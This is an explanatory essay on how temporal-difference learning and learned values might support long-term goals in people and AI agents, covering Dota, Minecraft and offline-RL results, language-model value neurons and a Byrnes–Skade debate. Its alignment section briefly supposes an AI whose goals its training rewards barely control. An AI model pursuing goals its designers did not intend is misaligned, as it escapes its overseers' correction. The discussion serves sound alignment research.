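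This theory explains an evening's work better than a career. O'Reilly and colleagues think an active goal probably lasts no more than hours or perhaps a few days, so a student who wants to become a surgeon has to pursue nearer goals such as "finish this chapter". Each time she finishes one, she has to select another, and the effort it requires counts against it. Suppose there is a 99.9 per cent chance each day that she chooses to continue, and a single refusal ends her training. Her chance of lasting five years is 0.999^1825, or about 16 per cent. Real students can take a day off without leaving medicine, so something must connect one day's choice with the next.

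The proposed link with dopamine is also uncertain over long periods. The dopamine ramps that Floeder and colleagues recorded in mice disappeared when rewards came less often.

### The next step or the distant future

Philosophers disagree about what connects those daily choices. The conference abstract *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026) contrasts two positions. The first, which it attributes to Sripada and to reinforcement-learning models, is that every decision is about what to do next. On this view, a student's career stays consistent because the rewards and her knowledge of them stay much the same, so she keeps making similar choices. Memory supplies facts and past experiences.

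The second position, from the philosopher Michael Bratman, is that people can also decide now what they will do later, forming an intention that controls what they do when the time comes. An intention is stable because people need more evidence to reconsider it than they needed to form it. On this view, memory has to preserve the decision as well as the facts behind it.

The abstract's test case for the two positions is an unpleasant task that someone must complete before Friday. She can put it off on any day from Monday, but each delay raises the risk that something will stop her from doing it. People can plan to do such a task early in the week and then do it.

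To see the difficulty for the next-step view, suppose the task takes 6 units of effort and missing the deadline would mean a loss of 80 units on the following Monday. Each day's delay adds a 5 per cent chance of missing it. As in the earlier example of hyperbolic discounting, she multiplies any effort or loss D days away by 1/(1 + D).

| When she compares the options | Cost of doing it on Monday | Cost of doing it on Tuesday |
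|---|---|---|
| 30 days before that Monday | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| On that Monday | 6 | 3.5 |

A month ahead, a person prefers to do a task on Monday. When Monday comes, she prefers Tuesday, and on Tuesday and Wednesday she again prefers to wait a day. There is about a 14 per cent chance that one of these three delays makes her miss the task. Otherwise, she does it on Thursday. If she had formed an intention a month earlier and did not reconsider it, she would do the task on Monday.

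The abstract rejects three replies from reinforcement learning. The first is that if someone does the task on Monday, she must have preferred to, so it was not really a sacrifice. This makes the theory very hard to refute. The second is that she calculates the growing risk and adopts a general policy of acting early. The third is that she rehearses the task in imagination and builds a successor representation, which might let her treat the whole sequence as one unit.

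The second reply is stronger than the abstract suggests. Without discounting, Monday costs 6 and Tuesday costs 6 + 0.05 × 80 = 10, so a person who decides only about the next step will act on Monday. The case is a problem for the next-step view only if her preferences reverse. Even then, a defender can say that carrying out a plan is itself rewarding. A reward of 3 for acting as planned reduces Monday's cost from 6 to 3, which is less than Tuesday's discounted cost of 3.5.

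This makes the two positions hard to distinguish by what people do, but they differ over what happens as the temptation grows. If the plan works through a reward, she should give in once the advantage of waiting exceeds 3 units. If an intention stops her from comparing the options, a somewhat larger advantage should make little difference until something prompts her to reconsider. The finding that people stop attending to alternative goals fits Bratman's view better, but they pursued their goals for only part of an experiment, not for years.

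Intention, in Bratman's sense, would have to be added to TD learning. A lasting thought such as "I'm getting lunch" can carry a value from one moment to the next, but the TD rule doesn't store decisions and exempt them from comparison with other values. The closest equivalent is a routine in hierarchical learning, which runs until it ends, but people change their methods more freely than a fixed routine allows. Neither Bratman's account nor the next-step view explains why someone chose the project, because an intention preserves a decision already made and the next-step view takes a set of rewards as given.

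### Resolve and suppression

The psychiatrist George Ainslie distinguishes two ways of resisting temptation, suppression and resolve. Suppression means pushing the temptation out of mind or holding back the impulse, which takes effort for as long as the temptation lasts. Resolve means seeing the present choice as a test case for many similar ones. For example, a student deciding whether to skip an evening's work asks what she can expect of herself on later evenings if she skips this one.

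Suppose watching television is worth 6 at once and studying is worth 10 the next day. If she discounts by 1/(1 + D), television is worth 6 and studying 5, so she watches television. Now suppose she believes that tonight's choice will decide what she does for ten evenings in a row:

television: 6 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) = 17.6

studying: 10 × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11) = 20.2

Grouping the choices makes studying win, although none of the rewards has changed. This happens because, under hyperbolic discounting, a one-day delay matters much less when both options are some way off. Grouping would not help a learner with a constant discount factor of 0.5 per day, because television would beat studying by 6 to 5 each evening, and adding up ten evenings would preserve that ratio.

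A TD learner could imitate part of this if its state included a record of its own past behavior. Suppose an unbroken run of study is worth 8, a broken one is worth 3, and an evening of television adds 4. Stopping is then worth 4 + 3 = 7 and continuing is worth 8, so the learner continues. It could learn these values from earlier runs, as it learns any others. Suppression fits more naturally into planning, as a decision not to follow a branch of the search or not to consider its rewards.

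But in Ainslie's account, resolve also depends on self-prediction. In an ordinary TD learner, a lapse changes the stored values by a fraction α, like any other experience. A person who relies on resolve may take the same lapse as evidence of what she will do every evening afterward. This requires a model of her own future choices, which the basic TD rule lacks. Self-prediction also explains why resolve can collapse after a single failure, and why people look for exceptions that won't count, such as a birthday.

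Resolve is better suited than suppression to a goal that takes years, because it makes each small choice matter in proportion to the whole series. But resolve works only if the series is worth something. The student in the example already knew that studying was worth 10 the next day. If she values the outcome of medical school at zero, a thousand evenings of study also add up to zero.

### How does the goal get chosen?

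Most of these proposals assume that a person has already chosen a goal. Molinaro and Collins suggest treating that choice like any other choice based on value, where the values can come from experience, a world model, or watching other people. Someone may want to be a doctor because she expects a good salary, or because people around her want to be doctors. Molinaro and Collins point out that this account risks being circular, since goals help determine what is rewarding and past rewards help determine which goals seem valuable.

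Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, offers a more exact rule. He considers an agent that sets its own goals and gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching each one. If it chose goals by their value alone, it would keep picking the nearest easy one. He proposes that it should choose the goal with the largest expected sum of future prediction errors. As in the example of the light and the juice, the errors in between cancel, which leaves

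appeal of a goal = true value − current estimate of its value

The true value here depends on how the agent would actually behave if it pursued the goal. The numbers below are invented.

| Goal | True value | Current estimate | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie a shoelace | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run five kilometres next month | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Prove a theorem far beyond the agent's ability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

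Under this rule, an agent favours goals that turn out better than expected, and a goal loses its appeal once the agent has learned to predict its value. This would explain why people look for a new challenge after meeting an old one. Gershman also allows a mixture of this appeal and ordinary value, so an agent can still enjoy what it has mastered. The proposal uses quantities already in TD learning, but it adds a second level of choice, where the agent decides what its reward will be.

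An agent doesn't know the true value of a goal, so it has to predict where positive errors will come from. It could predict a long run of them by remembering how its estimates improved during shorter runs. A first-year student thinking of becoming a surgeon has much less experience to predict from. If she could never become one by working as she does now, the true value in the formula is zero, no matter how good a surgeon she might be after learning to work differently. The rule may therefore lead an agent through a series of challenges just beyond its current ability without ever giving it a reason to commit to the final goal.

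## What have artificial agents achieved on long tasks, and by which methods?

Researchers have to infer a brain's learning rule from recordings and behaviour, but they choose an artificial agent's learning rule, reward and discount factor, and can measure how much it practises. Agents are therefore a cleaner test of what TD learning can do and what other methods it needs. They are a poor guide to how fast a person would learn, because some practise for thousands of years of game time.

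### From backgammon to Go

In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM described TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. Its only reward came at the end of each game, and it used the TD rule with eligibility traces to correct its earlier estimates of who would win. After 1.5 million games, and with a short search added, it played nearly as well as the best human players. Even random play produced wins to learn from, because every game of backgammon ends with a winner.

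In 2015 DeepMind researchers reported that they had trained one design of agent, which used a TD rule to learn the values of actions, on 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score. It reached at least 75 per cent of a professional tester's score on more than half of the games, but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. In that game the player has to climb down ladders, jump across gaps and avoid a skull before touching the key that earns the first points. Random button presses almost never achieve this, so the agent had no reward to learn from. Later programs did much better at the game, notably Go-Explore, which stored the places it had reached and returned to them to explore further.

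AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined learned values with a search through possible moves. DeepMind trained its value network to predict the final winner, not to match its own later estimates as TD learning does. AlphaGo's successor MuZero searched using a world model it had learned. In board games it learned values from final results, while in Atari games it used ten steps of real rewards and then its own later estimate. A program can therefore depend heavily on learned values without depending on TD learning.

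### Twenty thousand steps of Dota

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a typical game lasts 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times a game, whereas a chess game usually takes about 80 moves.

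The system had an actor and a critic. To judge an action, it added up the prediction errors that followed, with less weight on later ones:

credit for an action = δ(now) + γλ × δ(one step on) + (γλ)² × δ(two steps on) + …

With λ at 0.95, an error two seconds later counts for less than half as much as an immediate one, and an error a minute later counts for practically nothing. The actor could learn to make a move whose benefit came ten minutes later only if the critic's estimate rose within a few seconds of the move. The critic therefore had to supply almost all the long-range information, which is its role in TD theory.

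The discount factor also had to be very high. OpenAI reported in June 2018 that it had raised γ during training from 0.998 to 0.9997, which increased the delay that halves a reward's value from 46 seconds to five minutes. Even with γ at 0.9997, at the start of the game a win 20,000 steps away was worth only 0.25% of its full value.

The agent received many rewards before the game ended. It gained or lost reward for things like wealth, kills and deaths, which human players also use to judge how they are doing. OpenAI tested how much these rewards mattered in a simpler game with one player on each side. An agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly and stopped improving for a while, but it still reached the level of semi-professionals.

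Several things besides the critic helped OpenAI Five. It had a memory of what had happened earlier in the game. It played 80 per cent of its games against itself and the rest against older versions, so its opponents improved as it did. Hand-written rules chose which items to buy, and the game was limited to 17 of its 117 heroes. The 2018 version also practised by playing 180 years of games a day, and at that rate the final version's 180 days of training would come to more than 30,000 years.

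In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4 per cent of them. That figure counts 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins, but without them it still won 99 per cent.

OpenAI had expected this problem to require new ideas, such as hierarchical learning, but concluded that it had needed scale instead. The result is the best evidence here that a TD-style critic can support strategy over many minutes. But someone had to decide in advance which signs of progress to reward, and the system needed far more practice than any person gets.

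### Diamonds in Minecraft

To find a diamond in the video game Minecraft, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, mine and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe and then dig deep underground. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that the agent DreamerV3 learned to do this without human examples.

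The agent received a reward of 1 the first time it reached each of 12 milestones in an episode, from the first log to the diamond, and tiny rewards or penalties for changes in health. An episode lasted up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent trained on this task found a diamond within 100 million steps, about 58 days of continuous play.

DreamerV3 learned a world model that predicted future observations and rewards. It trained its actor and critic on imagined sequences of about 15 steps, which is less than a second of play. The critic learned to estimate the rewards beyond that point, using a TD rule with traces.

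The discount factor was about 0.997, so a reward lost half its value every 12 seconds. A diamond ten minutes away would keep less than a trillionth of its value. The diamond therefore had practically no influence on the agent when it chopped down its first tree, and the wood was valuable because it brought its own reward. The milestones split one long task into 12 shorter ones, which the researchers had put in the right order. They had also made blocks quicker to break, because an agent that is still acting partly at random rarely holds a button down for long enough.

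DreamerV3 could keep playing while it learned, so new experience could correct its world model. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) contrasts this success with the limits of agents that learn from a fixed set of records. Their world models are not accurate everywhere, and each wrong prediction becomes the starting point for the next, so the agents usually have to imagine only short sequences.

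### A billion recorded steps

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether TD learning fails on long tasks only because agents have too little data. Simulated robots learned from up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. They had to rearrange eight cubes, solve two versions of a button-pressing puzzle, or steer a humanoid body through a giant maze. The recordings came from scripted programs that moved around and handled objects without any particular goal.

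Park and colleagues tried four standard methods. Two learned values with TD, one learned them in another way, and one only imitated the records. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely with the eight cubes. As the data grew, their success rates often levelled off well below 100 per cent. A network 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects, using records made in the same way, so the type of data probably did not cause the failures.

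Using fewer estimates that build on one another worked better. One of the TD methods improved on many of the tasks when it added up real rewards over several steps before using its own estimate. On others, such as the cubes, choosing a subgoal first and then the actions leading to it helped more. A method called SHARSA did both and was the only type of method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them all.

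TD does not explain all of these failures, since the imitator had no value function and also failed with the cubes. Even an agent with perfect values would have to learn which movement suits each combination of situation and distant goal, and subgoals make that easier to learn.

Park and colleagues built a simulated combination lock to isolate the effect of TD. The lock is a row of up to 4,096 positions, and at each one, one choice moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared the one-step rule with a version that counted 64 real steps before using an estimate. Both fitted their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the end.

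### How small errors add up

The lock result follows from the arithmetic of the prediction error. Suppose γ is 1 and nothing is random. If we add up the errors δ along the whole route, the predictions in between cancel, as they did with the light and the juice, which leaves

sum of all the errors δ = correct value at the start − learned value at the start

In the corridor of rooms, repetition eventually brings every δ to zero. But a neural network uses the same connections for many situations, so improving one estimate can disturb another, and small errors remain. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each with an error of 0.01. If all the errors have the same sign, the value at the start is wrong by 10. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, and the value is typically wrong by 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.3.

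In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) derive both the sum and the square-root rule. They point out that a learner can therefore seem almost perfect at every step and still badly misjudge the value of the start of a long task. A lower discount factor limits this error by giving less weight to errors far ahead, but it also gives less weight to distant rewards.

Using n real steps before each estimate leaves fewer guesses in the chain. The drawback is that the learner then judges a situation partly by what happened next in the records, including any mistakes. Xu and colleagues give an approximate formula for the trade-off:

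(typical error at the start)² ≈ (H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

Here H is the number of steps in the task, L is the average squared error left after training, and A is how much reward the average recorded action loses compared with a good one. Suppose H is 1,000 and L is 0.0001.

| Real steps before each estimate (n) | Typical error with good records (A = 0.0001) | Typical error with poorer records (A = 0.001) |
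|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

With good records, longer stretches help. With poorer ones, they make the estimate worse than the one-step rule does.

### Replies and alternatives in 2026

Xu and colleagues' solution is to decide separately for each recorded action whether to extend the update beyond it. If the critic rates the action at least as highly as several alternatives, the update continues to the next step. Otherwise, the learner uses one-step TD. Across six groups of simulated robot tasks, this method succeeded 74 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the best ordinary TD method they tested. Yet 77 per cent of its updates covered only one step, so most of the benefit came from choosing which updates to extend. That choice depends on the critic's ratings, which is a weakness when the ratings are wrong.

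Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, also keep the TD rule, but add a penalty when the learned values break limits implied by several steps of recorded experience. They report better results than with one-step or multi-step TD. In Xu and colleagues' comparison on the six groups of tasks, this method succeeded 62 per cent of the time.

A more radical alternative joins two halves of a route instead of adding one step at a time. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the shortest route from A to C can't be longer than the route from A to B plus the route from B to C. A learner that knows every one-step route can join them into routes of two steps, then four, then eight. A route of 1,024 steps needs ten rounds of joining in the best case, whereas one-step TD needs about 1,024 updates in a row.

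This method applies only to tasks where the aim is to reach a particular situation, and it assumes that actions have predictable results. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can overestimate an action's value when results are unpredictable. Suppose an action leads half the time to a place one step from the goal and half the time to a place ten steps away. With the joining rule, the agent learns from the lucky cases that the goal is two steps away, but the action's true value, with γ at 0.99, equals that of a goal about 6.4 steps away. More data does not remove this error. *GTRL* corrects it by bringing back one-step TD, which averages over what may happen next, while still joining longer stretches.

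The order of learning matters too. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) measured errors on tasks of 256 to 2,048 steps. On the longest tasks, Transitive RL was less accurate than multi-step TD, apparently because it often joined short routes before it had learned them properly. A version that always learned the short routes first was the most accurate.

Nidadala and Guthi (2026) object in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that shortening the horizon can lose information that no amount of data will replace. In one of their examples, a greedy action earns a reward of 1 at every step but leads to a large penalty at the end. A learner that counts only the rewards within a short window will always choose it. The objection is correct for methods that ignore everything outside the window. It applies less to multi-step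 TD, which adds an estimate of the rewards after the window, provided the learner's description of the situation records that it has taken the greedy action.

Methods that use subgoals also need a way to find them. In *Goal Reduction with Loop-Removal Accelerates RL and Models Human Brain Activity*, Cheng and Brown let an agent wander at random and then removed the loops from its path. They used points on the remaining path to train a network to suggest a place between the agent and its goal. This sped up standard learning methods in grid mazes and with a robot arm. The network's activity also resembled human brain scans from a treasure-hunting task, though this is weak evidence that people find subgoals in the same way. Because the training examples came from places the agent had already been, the method offers little help with a goal far outside its experience.

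### Scoring whole answers

Reinforcement learning can also work without a value function. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such a method to train its language model DeepSeek-R1, which it described in 2025. In the simplest version, the model writes a group of answers to a mathematics or programming question, and a program checks which are right. Each answer then gets

credit = (its score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the scores

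Suppose one of four answers is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets a credit of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes every word of the right answer more likely, including any false starts, and every word of the wrong ones less likely. No critic estimates the value of a half-finished answer, and no later estimate corrects an earlier one.

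This resembles learning from final outcomes with λ at 1, which is noisy on long tasks. Comparing answers to the same question removes some of the noise, because a hard question lowers all their scores. With this method, one version of DeepSeek's model went from solving about 16 per cent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition to solving more than 70 per cent. DeepSeek also tried a search guided by learned values, as in AlphaGo, but found it hard to train a good enough value model for text.

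This method also depends on a first success, because when every answer in a group is wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 answers has about a 15 per cent chance of including a right one, but at one success in a million attempts the chance falls to about one in 60,000. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, makes a first success far more likely because the text includes many worked solutions written by people.

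### Value-like units in language models

A model trained without a value function might still develop something like one. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of this in the numbers that make up a model's internal state, which they call neurons. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from the neurons whether the model would answer correctly. The probe predicted about as well when they kept fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons, and they named the ones they kept value neurons.

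They also looked for units that follow the TD error. They split the model's answers into paragraphs and had it finish each answer many times from every paragraph break to estimate its chance of success. If a paragraph raises that chance from 0.3 to 0.8, the TD error is 0.5 when γ is 1. A second probe could predict large changes like this from a similarly small set of units, which the researchers called dopamine neurons.

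Setting the top 1 per cent of value neurons in one layer to zero cut a model's score on a mathematics test from 75 to 37 per cent, but changed its scores on two tests of factual recall by less than four percentage points. Doing the same to randomly chosen units made little difference to the mathematics score. The error-like units were also useful. When the second probe picked the best of four candidate next paragraphs at each stage, three models averaged 72 per cent on the mathematics test, compared with 66 per cent when the choice was random.

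Some of the other evidence is modest. When a model would get one of two questions right and the other wrong, its value neurons ranked the pair correctly about 67 per cent of the time before it had written anything. Ranking by question length alone was correct 62 per cent of the time. The researchers call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons they picked may overlap with ones that have unusually large activity, and removing those could do damage for other reasons.

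The name "dopamine neurons" also overstates the similarity to the brain. A dopamine burst changes what a rat learns, but when these units register that a language model's prospects have improved as it writes an answer, nothing learns from them. The value neurons don't show that the model was trained by TD learning, either. The researchers used the TD rule to train their first probe, and they found value neurons in models such as Llama 3.1, whose developers describe a training process without TD learning. Any system that is good at a task may come to represent how well it is doing, regardless of how it was trained.

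### Tasks that take people hours

The strongest AI agents can now complete some tasks that would take a skilled person more than a working day. METR, which tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in human working hours, for a model to complete it half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks.

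The companies that build these models do not publish their training methods in enough detail for their results on long tasks to count as evidence for TD learning. They may have used a critic, scores for whole answers, imitation of successful attempts or a mixture of these, and any of them might produce the same result. A task that takes a person 16 hours may also provide feedback along the way, since an agent that writes software can run it and see whether it works.

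The agent can also usually read the text of its instructions throughout the task, and it can write itself plans and notes. Its goal therefore lasts for the whole task, much as the thought "I'm getting lunch" lasts through a bus ride, but the goal came from the person who gave the instructions. To find out what TD learning contributes, a developer would have to train the same model with and without a learned critic and compare the two on tasks of this length.

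## Can learned values direct the pursuit of very hard goals?

An AI agent usually gets its goal for a long task from written instructions, but a person pursuing an extremely hard goal has to keep finding it worth the effort. How people do this matters for AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what their designers intend. If learned values direct people, then the rewards that trained those values also shaped their goals. If something else directs them, an AI that works in a similar way might end up with goals that its rewards barely control.

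Two researchers, Steven Byrnes and his critic Simon Skade, argued about this question in comments on *steve2152's Shortform*, apparently in the spring of 2025. Byrnes opened this page of short notes in 2019, and it also appears as *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*. He works on the safety of future AI systems that would learn as he thinks brains do. Skade writes as Towards_Keeperhood. The exchange was informal. Neither ran an experiment, and Skade in particular was thinking aloud and revised his position as he went.

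### Scoring a thought

In Byrnes's model, a plan is one kind of thought. A "thought generator", which contains the world model, produces a thought such as "I'm going to pick the lock on the cabinet and eat the candy inside". The value function gives the thought a score, which Byrnes calls a valence guess. If the score is positive, the person keeps thinking the thought and acts on it, but if it is negative, she drops it and another thought comes to mind.

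The score is roughly a weighted sum:

valence guess = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + …

Each a is how strongly a concept is active in the thought, and each w is how good or bad that concept has come to seem through experience. Suppose eating candy has a weight of +5, standing up when tired has −2, and fiddling with a lock has −1 (the numbers are invented). If she expects the lock to open easily, "eating candy" might be active at 0.9 and the other two concepts at 1, so the plan scores 0.9 × 5 − 2 − 1 = 1.5. If she expects the job to take six hours, "eating candy" might be active at only 0.2, so the plan scores 0.2 × 5 − 2 − 1 = −2 and she stays on the sofa.

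The weights are the same in both cases, and only her beliefs about the lock differ. Byrnes describes this as a division of labour in which the world model covers what is true and the value function covers what is desirable. She can't make the plan attractive by deciding to believe it will work, any more than she can decide to believe that she is scuba diving.

Circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus then set the actual valence. They usually copy the guess, but when something innately good or bad happens, such as a sweet taste or a stubbed toe, they override it, and a TD-like rule adjusts the weights of the active concepts to match the new valence. This is how candy got its +5. When a person walks upstairs for a sweater, nothing good happens during the thirty seconds it takes to get there, but they keep climbing because the brainstem keeps copying a positive guess.

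The score applies to a thought about an object, so one object can have several values. Byrnes argues that "eating this sandwich" has no single predicted reward, since a person can think about the sandwich in many ways.

The simpler the value function is, the more it depends on the concepts in the world model. A weighted sum, for example, cannot by itself assign positive value to candy and to her sister's company but negative value to eating her sister's candy. The world model has to supply another concept, such as stealing, which has its own negative weight.

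### How Byrnes's view of TD changed

Before Byrnes came to think that the brain uses something like TD learning, he suggested in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* that no part of it does. He followed a model by Randall O'Reilly in which one circuit learns to predict the reward that is about to arrive, and the brain subtracts this prediction from the reward. He doubted simple TD learning partly because, as he read the theory, the dopamine response to a light should grow exactly as fast as the response to the juice declines, but in experiments the response to the light grows faster.

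In January 2023 he added a notice that the essay contained important errors. In the account he revised in 2026, the circuit combines supervised learning and TD learning. When the brainstem overrides the circuit's guess, the circuit learns from that outside correction, as a supervised learner learns from being shown the right answer. When the brainstem copies the guess, each new guess becomes the target for the one just before it, as in TD learning.

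Byrnes also says he corrected or deleted some speculative claims about neuroscience when he updated this work, and he doesn't claim to have proved the current version. His dispute with Skade depends only on the weaker claim that people learn values gradually from reward.

### Does the value function learn too slowly?

Skade doubted that such a simple value function could guide anyone through an extremely hard task. A person facing such a task has not tried enough similar plans to learn which kinds succeed. He argued that she would learn good strategies too slowly even if she were rewarded every time she moved closer to the goal. He thought the ability to solve the problem must come mainly from the world model, because it can draw conclusions about situations she has never faced.

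Byrnes replied with the candy example. The world model already predicts whether picking locks will work, so the value function only has to score the predicted result. Skade accepted this and called his own earlier description confused.

The reply works well when a plan ends in something the person already values. A chemist can be drawn to an untried method if she expects it to produce a drug that relieves pain. But if she can't tell which of ten experiments would lead to the drug, the prospect of relieving pain adds equally little to the value of each plan, so the value function can't rank them.

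Richard Sutton, who helped to develop TD learning, gave a different defence in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a value function turns a distant goal into immediate signals. Suppose a company founder values eventual success at 100 and thinks she has a 10 per cent chance of it, so her present situation is worth 10. Signing her first customer raises the chance to 15 per cent. With γ at 1, she immediately gets a prediction error of +5, which reinforces whatever she did to win the customer. The rat at the junction likewise learned from a left turn before it reached any food.

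This deals with the delay, as long as her estimates are roughly right. A chess player can learn what a captured piece is worth from hundreds of finished games, and OpenAI's Dota agent learned from thousands of years of play. A first-time founder has never finished building a company, so she can't have learned the figures of 10 and 15 per cent through TD learning from her own career. She got them from reading, advice and reasoning about her market. She can learn from good estimates in the way Sutton describes, but on a first attempt those estimates still have to come from the world model, as Skade would expect.

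People can assign credit across years by using their world models, without any help from TD learning. After selling her company, the founder can look back over ten years, work out that one early hire made the difference, and give that advice to someone else. One could argue that people never solve credit assignment over such long periods. By the time of the sale, any trace that her early decisions left at her synapses has long since faded, and she may never start another company. On this view, she spent ten years doing things that seemed worthwhile at the time, and she succeeded because she followed customs that had worked for other people. That may describe much of ordinary life, but it doesn't account for her ability to work out afterwards which decision mattered.

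### Long chains of subgoals

Skade next pointed out that a hard project can involve a chain of subgoals too long to keep in mind all at once. He said he works in the hope of a future in which happy people with interesting lives fill the galaxies, but doesn't usually picture this while working. So each task can't be getting its value directly from the final outcome.

He suggested that the world model could work backwards from the final goal and store an estimate of expected utility with each subgoal. Expected utility is how good the possible results are on average, weighted by probability. Suppose the final goal is worth 100, completing a proof would give a 20 per cent chance of reaching it, and a preliminary result would give a 10 per cent chance of completing the proof. If these are the only routes, the proof is worth 20 and the preliminary result 2. A mathematician could then work on the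 preliminary result with only the 2 in mind, as long as her value function had learned to score thoughts in proportion to their attached estimates.

Byrnes replied that concepts can be hierarchical. Someone assembling a bookcase can think "I'm following the instructions" without thinking of every step, much as the thought "I'm getting lunch" lasted through the whole bus ride in his answer to the holiday objection. This works well for a bookcase because somebody has already written the instructions, but a new proof has none. The thought "I'm making progress on the proof" can keep the mathematician working, but it makes a useless preliminary result as attractive as a useful one unless her world model represents the difference.

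He also doubted that a value function would learn to trust estimates of expected utility just because doing so helps with long tasks. He called the updating rule "a simple equation / mechanism, not an intelligent force with foresight". TD learning indeed cannot strengthen a habit because of benefits that have not yet arrived, but it can strengthen one that has already led to rewards. If a student has often done well in coursework by estimating which task matters most and starting there, the idea of following her own estimates could gain value, and she could apply it to a longer project.

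### Approval as an immediate reward

Byrnes's main reply was that a distant outcome usually isn't what motivates people. He told Skade that his immediate motives for working on AI safety were probably mainly social. Someone saving for a car can proudly tell her friends about it from the first month, so saving is rewarding straight away rather than a sacrifice for a later benefit. Once she has formed the association, saving feels good even when she isn't thinking about her friends.

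He thinks people so rarely begin a long plan without social approval that others are suspicious of anyone who does. His example is earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to give the money to charity. He expects most people who hear of it for the first time to conclude that someone doing this is lying or is a psychopath.

Byrnes treats approval as an innate reward, like sweetness or warmth, and in later posts he calls it Approval Reward. TD learning needs some reward before the first success, and most other explanations of long-range goals don't include one. Approval could provide it without any change to the learning rule. For example, a student who tells an admired aunt that she wants to be a surgeon may get approval that evening. Approval could also explain why the student's sister wants to be a pilot, if the two admire different people.

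The evidence for this is everyday observation, though, and some cases fit it badly. A woman may save in secret for years to leave a violent partner, for example. Byrnes can answer that imagined approval counts too, because in his model reward depends on what a person is thinking as well as on what happens to her. Someone alone in bed can make himself laugh by thinking of something funny, and the pleasure is a real reward. Imagining that an admired person is impressed might work in the same way. But if imagined approval counts, approval can explain almost any long pursuit, including one that everybody the person knows condemns.

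Skade was puzzled that a brain would reward someone for imagining approval, when it could reward her only for receiving it and leave the value function to predict it. If imagined approval is only a learned prediction, it should gradually stop motivating her when no real approval follows, just as a light loses its value when the juice stops. But if imagining approval is rewarding in itself, it could motivate her for a lifetime, even if the person she admires is dead or fictional.

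Skade thought that people do sometimes take values from fictional characters, which would favour Byrnes's design, but that the effect was usually weak or rare. He suspected that admirers ask themselves what the character would do, without imagining that the character is impressed with them.

Even if Byrnes is right about where the motivation comes from, approval is an unreliable guide to which actions will achieve a goal. Telling friends about a planned novel may bring more approval than writing it.

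### Choosing between plans

Skade accepted that social reward probably motivates long-range work in people, including himself. But he distinguished the motivation to work from the choice of what to work on. Wanting to be someone his role models would admire might keep him working, but he can't judge from that desire whether plan A or plan B would do more to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. He makes estimates to decide that, and he argued that such choices add up to an achievement over many years.

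He also thought that feelings were too crude to guide such choices. Saving 1,000 lives doesn't feel 1,000 times as good as saving one. Suppose that saving one life has a felt value of 1 and saving 1,000 has a felt value of 4. Plan A is certain to save one life. Plan B has a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000, which is 10 lives on average.

| Way of comparing the plans | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
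| Average number of lives saved | 1 | 10 |
| Felt value multiplied by the chance of success | 1 | 0.04 |
| The same, plus 3 for "the plan that saves more lives on average" | 1 | 3.04 |

If she went by felt value alone, she would choose plan A. But if she does the arithmetic and is drawn to the idea of saving more lives on average for its own sake, she will choose plan B.

In Byrnes's model, value predicts only the next reward, which is a reason to expect felt value to be a poor measure of quantity. He notes that 40 seconds of pain from a stubbed toe doesn't seem twice as bad as 20 seconds. If a person's valuations don't add up over seconds of her own pain, they are unlikely to add up over other people's lives.

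The last row of the table combines elements from both sides of the dispute. The world model supplies the averages of 1 and 10, which determine the plan she picks. The value function supplies the 3, without which the averages would not affect her choice. Byrnes described the choice between Skade's two plans similarly, with the world model predicting which plan lowers the risk more and the value function making a lower risk attractive. He also granted that someone could come to highly value a concept like "I will have high expected utility", and that she would then tend to act on her explicit estimates.

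After that concession, the two hardly disagree about how a careful person chooses. Skade went too far in saying that the choice of plan doesn't depend on the value function, because with a weight of −3 instead of +3 she would avoid plan B. But that one weight may be all the value function has to contribute, in which case how well she chooses depends almost entirely on her estimates.

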